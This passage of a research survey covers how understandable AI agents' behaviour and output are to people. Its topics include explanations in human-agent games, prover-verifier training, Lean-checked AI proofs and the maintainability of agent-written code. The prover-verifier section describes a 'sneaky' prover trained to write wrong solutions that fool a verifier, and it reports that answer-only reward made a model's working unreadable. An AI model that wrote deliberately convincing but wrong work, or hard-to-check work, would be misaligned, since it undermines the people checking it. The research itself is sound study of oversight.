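People may judge their understanding better if they can look for evidence against it. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares HIGHLIGHTS clips with ASQ-IT, a system that lets users ask to see particular kinds of behaviour. Six of the eight people who used ASQ-IT adjusted their confidence for good reasons, such as seeing behaviour that contradicted their hypothesis. Four of the five who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips also had good reasons, but those who became less confident did so because they had learned nothing useful from the clips. With only 13 participants, the study suggests how interaction might help but can't establish how much.

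Language models can explain an agent's behaviour in ordinary language. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which people watched part of an agent's path, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. They were right much more often after reading the language model's explanation than with no explanation or one from a template. Their accuracy with the language model's explanations was not significantly different from their accuracy with explanations by human experts.

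A language model can also explain its own answers, but the explanation may not match how it reached them. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations still help people predict a model's answers. People saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without seeing its explanation and then after seeing it. For example, the original question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the altered one whether it could outrun a sports car. People predicted more accurately with the explanation, and the reasons they gave for their predictions also suggested that the explanation had helped.

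The benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the question and on who was predicting. When Hong and Roth had two other language models predict the answers, the explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model had less room to improve because it could already predict more of the answers without explanations.

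### Explanations while playing

Most of these experiments gave people time to study an explanation. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) compared watching an agent with working beside it. A person and an agent made a house together in the building game Minecraft. Both could collect and craft materials, but only the person could build. The agent followed hand-written rules, which the researchers could display in full as a decision tree, a diagram of the conditions that lead to each action. A simpler display showed only a short phrase about the agent's current status.

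First, 48 people watched recordings that stopped every two minutes for questions. Both displays helped them understand the agent's current decisions, but only the tree helped them predict what it would do next.

Another 30 people then built the house with the agent. All had at least 20 hours' experience of the game, but Paleja and colleagues divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts according to how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but not with the tree. Experts took longer with explanations, and longer still when the display also showed the agent's guess about what they were doing. The tree, which had been the best display for people with nothing else to do, was too much for people who were also building a house.

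Participants thought they were playing with three different agents, although only the display changed. They rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations. The higher ratings can't have come from better play by the agent or, among the experts, from a faster result. An explanation can evidently improve a partner's opinion of an agent while slowing the team.

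Whether a message before each move saves time could depend on the human's experience. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reading a message takes one second and misreading a move loses the team six. A novice misreads 30% of the agent's moves, and a message before each move reduces this to 10%. The messages then save an average of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 seconds per move, slightly more than they take to read. An expert misreads only 10% of moves, and the messages reduce this to 5%. Each message then saves an average of 0.3 seconds, for a net loss of 0.7 seconds. If the agent sent messages only before moves that the expert would misread 40% of the time, and reduced that to 10%, each message would produce a net gain of 0.8 seconds.

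*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) used selective messages of this kind in Overcooked. The agent's upper level chooses one of 12 subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and its lower level carries it out. The program can therefore report the chosen subtask without inferring it from the agent's behaviour. In a pilot test, people couldn't keep up with a message at every step. The final version sent a message at most once every six seconds, mainly when the person was in the way or the agent was about to do something essential.

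Thirty-eight people, most of them experienced gamers, played four short games in *Counter Circuit* with text messages, spoken messages or none. The groups with messages averaged 114 points and the group without averaged 125, but the groups with messages improved faster, by 9.3 points a game compared with 4.6. Neither difference was statistically significant. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt. But if scores rose steadily at these rates, the groups with messages were about 18 points behind in the first game and still about 4 behind in the last, so they may only have been catching up.

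Several people didn't notice the text until later games, and one, who had been watching the middle of the screen, noticed it only in the last game. Everyone noticed the voice, but it made people feel less attached to the agent. On a seven-point scale, they rated their bond with it an average of 3.2 with speech, 4.3 with text and 4.7 with no messages. One person who played with the silent agent wrote, "I think we became friends."

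Fernandes and Sardinha think that speech made people expect a commitment the agent couldn't keep. The upper level chooses a subtask again at every step, so the agent may truthfully announce one and switch to another a moment later. A participant who read the text complained that the agent said "it was going to do A and then did B or C". Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and only ten people heard the voice.

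The agents in Honor of Kings kept each chosen command for 20 seconds, which gave their teammates time to act on it. Designers could make the Overcooked agent keep its announced subtask in the same way, but it would sometimes continue a subtask that was no longer useful. They might avoid this by having the agent announce a subtask only when it is unlikely to switch to another. OpenAI Five's decoders suggest how a program could estimate that likelihood, since they learned to predict what a hero would do up to a minute and a half later, including any changes of plan.

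## Written work: correct proofs and code that colleagues cannot follow

A teammate in Overcooked has seconds to interpret an agent's actions, while someone who receives a proof or program from a language model can reread it for days and may still be unable to tell whether it is right or how to build on it. Reinforcement learning can contribute to this problem too, because a reward for correct answers does not depend on whether anyone can follow the working.

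Legibility means something different for written work. People watching Dragan's robot had to infer which cup it was reaching for. The reader of a proof already knows the goal, because the theorem states it, and has to judge whether the argument gets there. Written work is legible if a reader can verify and use it quickly and accurately. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, mention Dragan's definition but measure how accurately people can judge a solution's correctness in a short time. This measure doesn't show whether readers can use the work. For example, a programmer can confirm that a program passes its tests without knowing which part to change when a customer wants something new.

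### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems with known answers. When they rewarded it only for the final answer, its accuracy rose. But its solutions grew longer, with several approaches to the same problem, and later in training they became largely unintelligible.

Seventy-five paid raters made almost 16,000 judgements of solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. They could reliably tell right from wrong in the original model's solutions, which resembled the human-written maths it had learned from. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that their errors nearly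 doubled. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, which is where a reader's check is most useful.

The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using solutions from earlier rounds.
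2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that convince it.

The sneaky solutions then become training examples for the verifier, so a trick that works in one round usually fails in the next.

The designers of the reward put a lot of weight on readability. For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions. Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the batch average. If *V*′ is above zero, a helpful prover gets *V*′ for a correct solution and −*V*′ for an incorrect one. If *V*′ is zero or below, the prover gets −1 either way. A correct solution that is slightly less convincing than average gets −1, while an incorrect one that scores 0.5 above average gets −0.5. A version that put correctness first trained less well, even though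 this scheme looks perverse.

By the end of training, raters could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's. The prover's accuracy had risen about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training for correct answers alone.

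The method depended on the size of the verifier. With a verifier ten times smaller than usual, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive filler. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. The result resembles self-play, where copies of an agent settle on signals that outsiders can't interpret, but the suspected cause is different.

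The experiment is good evidence that a small model can stand in for a human reader, at least on easy problems with known answers. It is weaker evidence about colleagues, who usually have more than 45 seconds and might eventually work out a confusing solution. The raters also never had to extend or reuse the solutions.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training a model to write checkable solutions. Following a suggestion by Kirchner and colleagues, they split the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator learns to rewrite the solver's work in a checkable form without changing its answer. On a test set of 1,024 problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, while a single model doing both jobs got 22.3%. This shows that translation can preserve accuracy. The translations also became shorter and better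 organised over the rounds, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on people, so the experiment doesn't show whether they help a human reader.

### Notes from newer reasoning models

Reasoning models learn to write long working notes before they answer, largely through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how useful these notes are to a less capable reader. They collected 84,396 sets of notes from 12 open models, showed increasingly long portions of each to two much weaker models, and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer.

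The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for the usefulness of its notes. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness and conclude that the best performers help weak readers least. Their rankings only partly support this. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, and DeepSeek-R1, which was about as accurate, ranked third for usefulness. Ranking the 12 models by their overall results gives a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily be chance.

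Brevity didn't make notes more useful. Gemma-3-12B's notes averaged 686 tokens (words or parts of words) and ranked seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B's averaged 5,716 and ranked second. People might well prefer the shorter notes, but the study had no human participants. It also compares different models instead of one model before and after reinforcement learning. Kirchner and colleagues' older experiment is therefore still the more direct evidence that rewarding only the answer makes the working harder to read.

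### Proofs that a computer has checked

By autumn 2026, language models were solving major open problems in mathematics, and the experts reading the results were struggling to keep up. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve such problems but argue that solving them is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution was a reliable sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it until, ideally, students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories object that AI companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or isolate the new ideas.

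The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is the extreme case because no human could read all of it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the conjecture in November with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge published roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small program, tests each step against basic rules of logic. The organisation that develops Lean ran the check and had "full confidence" in the result.

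A check like this does most of the verifying for readers. They still have to make sure that the theorem in the code is the one they care about, as the mathematician James Maynard warns in a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. To do so, they need to read the definitions and the final statement instead of 17 million lines. Mathematicians can also use the result immediately, because many existing theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

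But the check doesn't explain why the method works, which someone would need to know to adapt it to another problem. In the same report, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Another mathematician, Steven Strogatz, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore, so at least one person may understand the outline. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo released an unfinished proof he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, his former supervisor, could read it and found no major gaps, though Masullo said it was not fit for submission.

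In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees with the medallists. He grants that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks that what counts as understanding changes. He says the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and that a "village" of mathematicians could interpret an AI proof together. The comparison is fair up to a point, but people wrote the classification, so each part presumably had at least one author who understood it. A village reading an AI proof may have to start without anyone who understands it.

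Conversely, a readable proof may be wrong if no computer has checked it. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI, warns that models produce plausible arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one model and soon withdrew three. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, those three came from a group that had no computer-checkable proofs in Lean.

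### Proofs that colleagues can use

Mathematicians have already reworked several AI proofs so that their colleagues can work with them. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve some basic problems. One of these, 3SUM, is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. An internal Anthropic model found the proof. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams explains that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

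The new method lowers the exponent in 3SUM's running time from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, this would reduce the number of steps by about 1%, ignoring any overheads. The result matters because of what it refutes and because other researchers may be able to extend the idea. To do that, they need a proof they can follow.

A proof from November concerns the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that, for yes-or-no questions, an ordinary computer can efficiently imitate a quantum one on most inputs. Efficiency here is measured by how much of the input the computer has to read. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, explains that instances of an Anthropic model found the proof and that Lean has checked it. The model also wrote the first draft of the paper, which Turturean edited. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing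 problem* reports that Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, considered the proof correct but did not fully understand it.

Turturean shared the proof with four other researchers, who worked through it and wrote an explanation. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) organises the argument into four steps and connects each one to earlier research. It proves a weaker numerical bound so that the main ideas stand out. Kim and Lee's solver and translator divide the work in the same way, and both arrangements avoid the legibility tax because the stronger original is still available. Blanc and colleagues had help from Anthropic's public models, so AI can also help make a proof easier to follow.

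Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) proved the conjecture by a different route in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They used only a special case of one inequality from Turturean's paper, and they gave their own proof of it. Lean can confirm that an inequality holds, but these researchers also had to recognise that it would be useful in their own argument.

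People have also improved an AI result after understanding it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The new construction gives at least about *n*^(1+ε) pairs for some small ε. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog, reports that a group of mathematicians wrote a shorter, simplified version with an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin then sharpened every step and raised ε to 0.014. With Sawin's value, the extra factor *n*^ε reaches 2 at about 2 × 10²¹ points, whereas the earlier value requires a number of points with more than 10³⁶ digits.

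These are famous problems, so experts were willing to spend time on them. *Even more on AI and math* describes its author's attempt to read an AI solution to one of their own open problems. The attempt took so long that the author fell behind on other work, and they weren't sure it had given them more detailed intuition. OpenAI's October manuscripts fall into 372 groups, and Zvi puts the average computing time at three hours per solution. If one expert needed a month to digest each group, the whole release would take 31 years.

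### Taking over an agent's code

Software developers have a similar problem, though they check their work with tests instead of Lean. A program can pass its tests and still be hard to change, and people usually have to change it. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) counted 1,543 later changes to files that AI agents had created. Human developers made 83% of them, mostly to add or alter features. Some of those developers may have used AI without recording it, but they were still responsible for the result.

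Many developers like working with agents but find the agents' code demanding to review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload and 72% that agents made coding more enjoyable. Yet 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. One developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) complained of "lazy, sloppy, repetitive, and overly defensive code", even with tests in place.

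These are opinions, and people often misjudge their own understanding. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some worked with an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew they would be tested afterwards.

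Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements than students with the chatbot. But on 12 follow-up questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a particular piece was for, they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, a large gap. In both groups, students who already knew more about web programming understood their code better. With the agent, however, their websites were no better than the novices', so a good website was little evidence that its author understood the code.

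The gap may overstate how hard the code is to take over. Students answered without seeing their files, apart from short extracts, whereas a developer taking over a program has it open. The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on questions about what would happen if a piece of code changed, which are probably the closest to what a maintainer needs to know.

Balepur and colleagues also tested how well students could extend their own websites. Both groups had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, but it had started with more complete websites. After adjusting for this head start, the researchers found that the agent group did worse. That adjustment is debatable, because a student who built an equally good website without the agent was probably the better programmer, and a 12-question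 background quiz can only partly correct for this. It is safer to conclude that most of the agent group's advantage disappeared when students had to continue without the agent. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a much weaker model than those now available, so the size of the effect may differ with current models.

The students preferred the agent even though they felt they understood their code less well. In Hanabi, experienced players disliked a partner whose moves they couldn't follow. Timing is one likely reason for the difference. A misread hint can lose a life on the next turn, but a programmer may not need to understand a function until months later, when someone asks for a change.

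How people work with an agent also seems to affect how well they understand its work. Students who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically understood less, though they may simply have been less interested. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), an earlier observational study, found that developers asked the agent to explain its changes in only 11% of prompts and asked for new changes in 50%. *Rasoi* (2026) describes a tool that shows how an agent's edit changed a program's structure, so developers can see whether the edit stayed within the expected scope before reading it line by line.

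Designers could also train agents to write code that is easier to take over. Balepur and colleagues found that students understood more when the agent's code was simpler, and they suggest using readability measures in training. Kirchner and colleagues hoped to extend their game to programming. A small model could then try to add a feature to the agent's program, as well as judge whether the program is correct, and the agent would earn reward if the new version worked. Researchers would then need to give the same task to human developers, because code that a small model can extend may still confuse a person.
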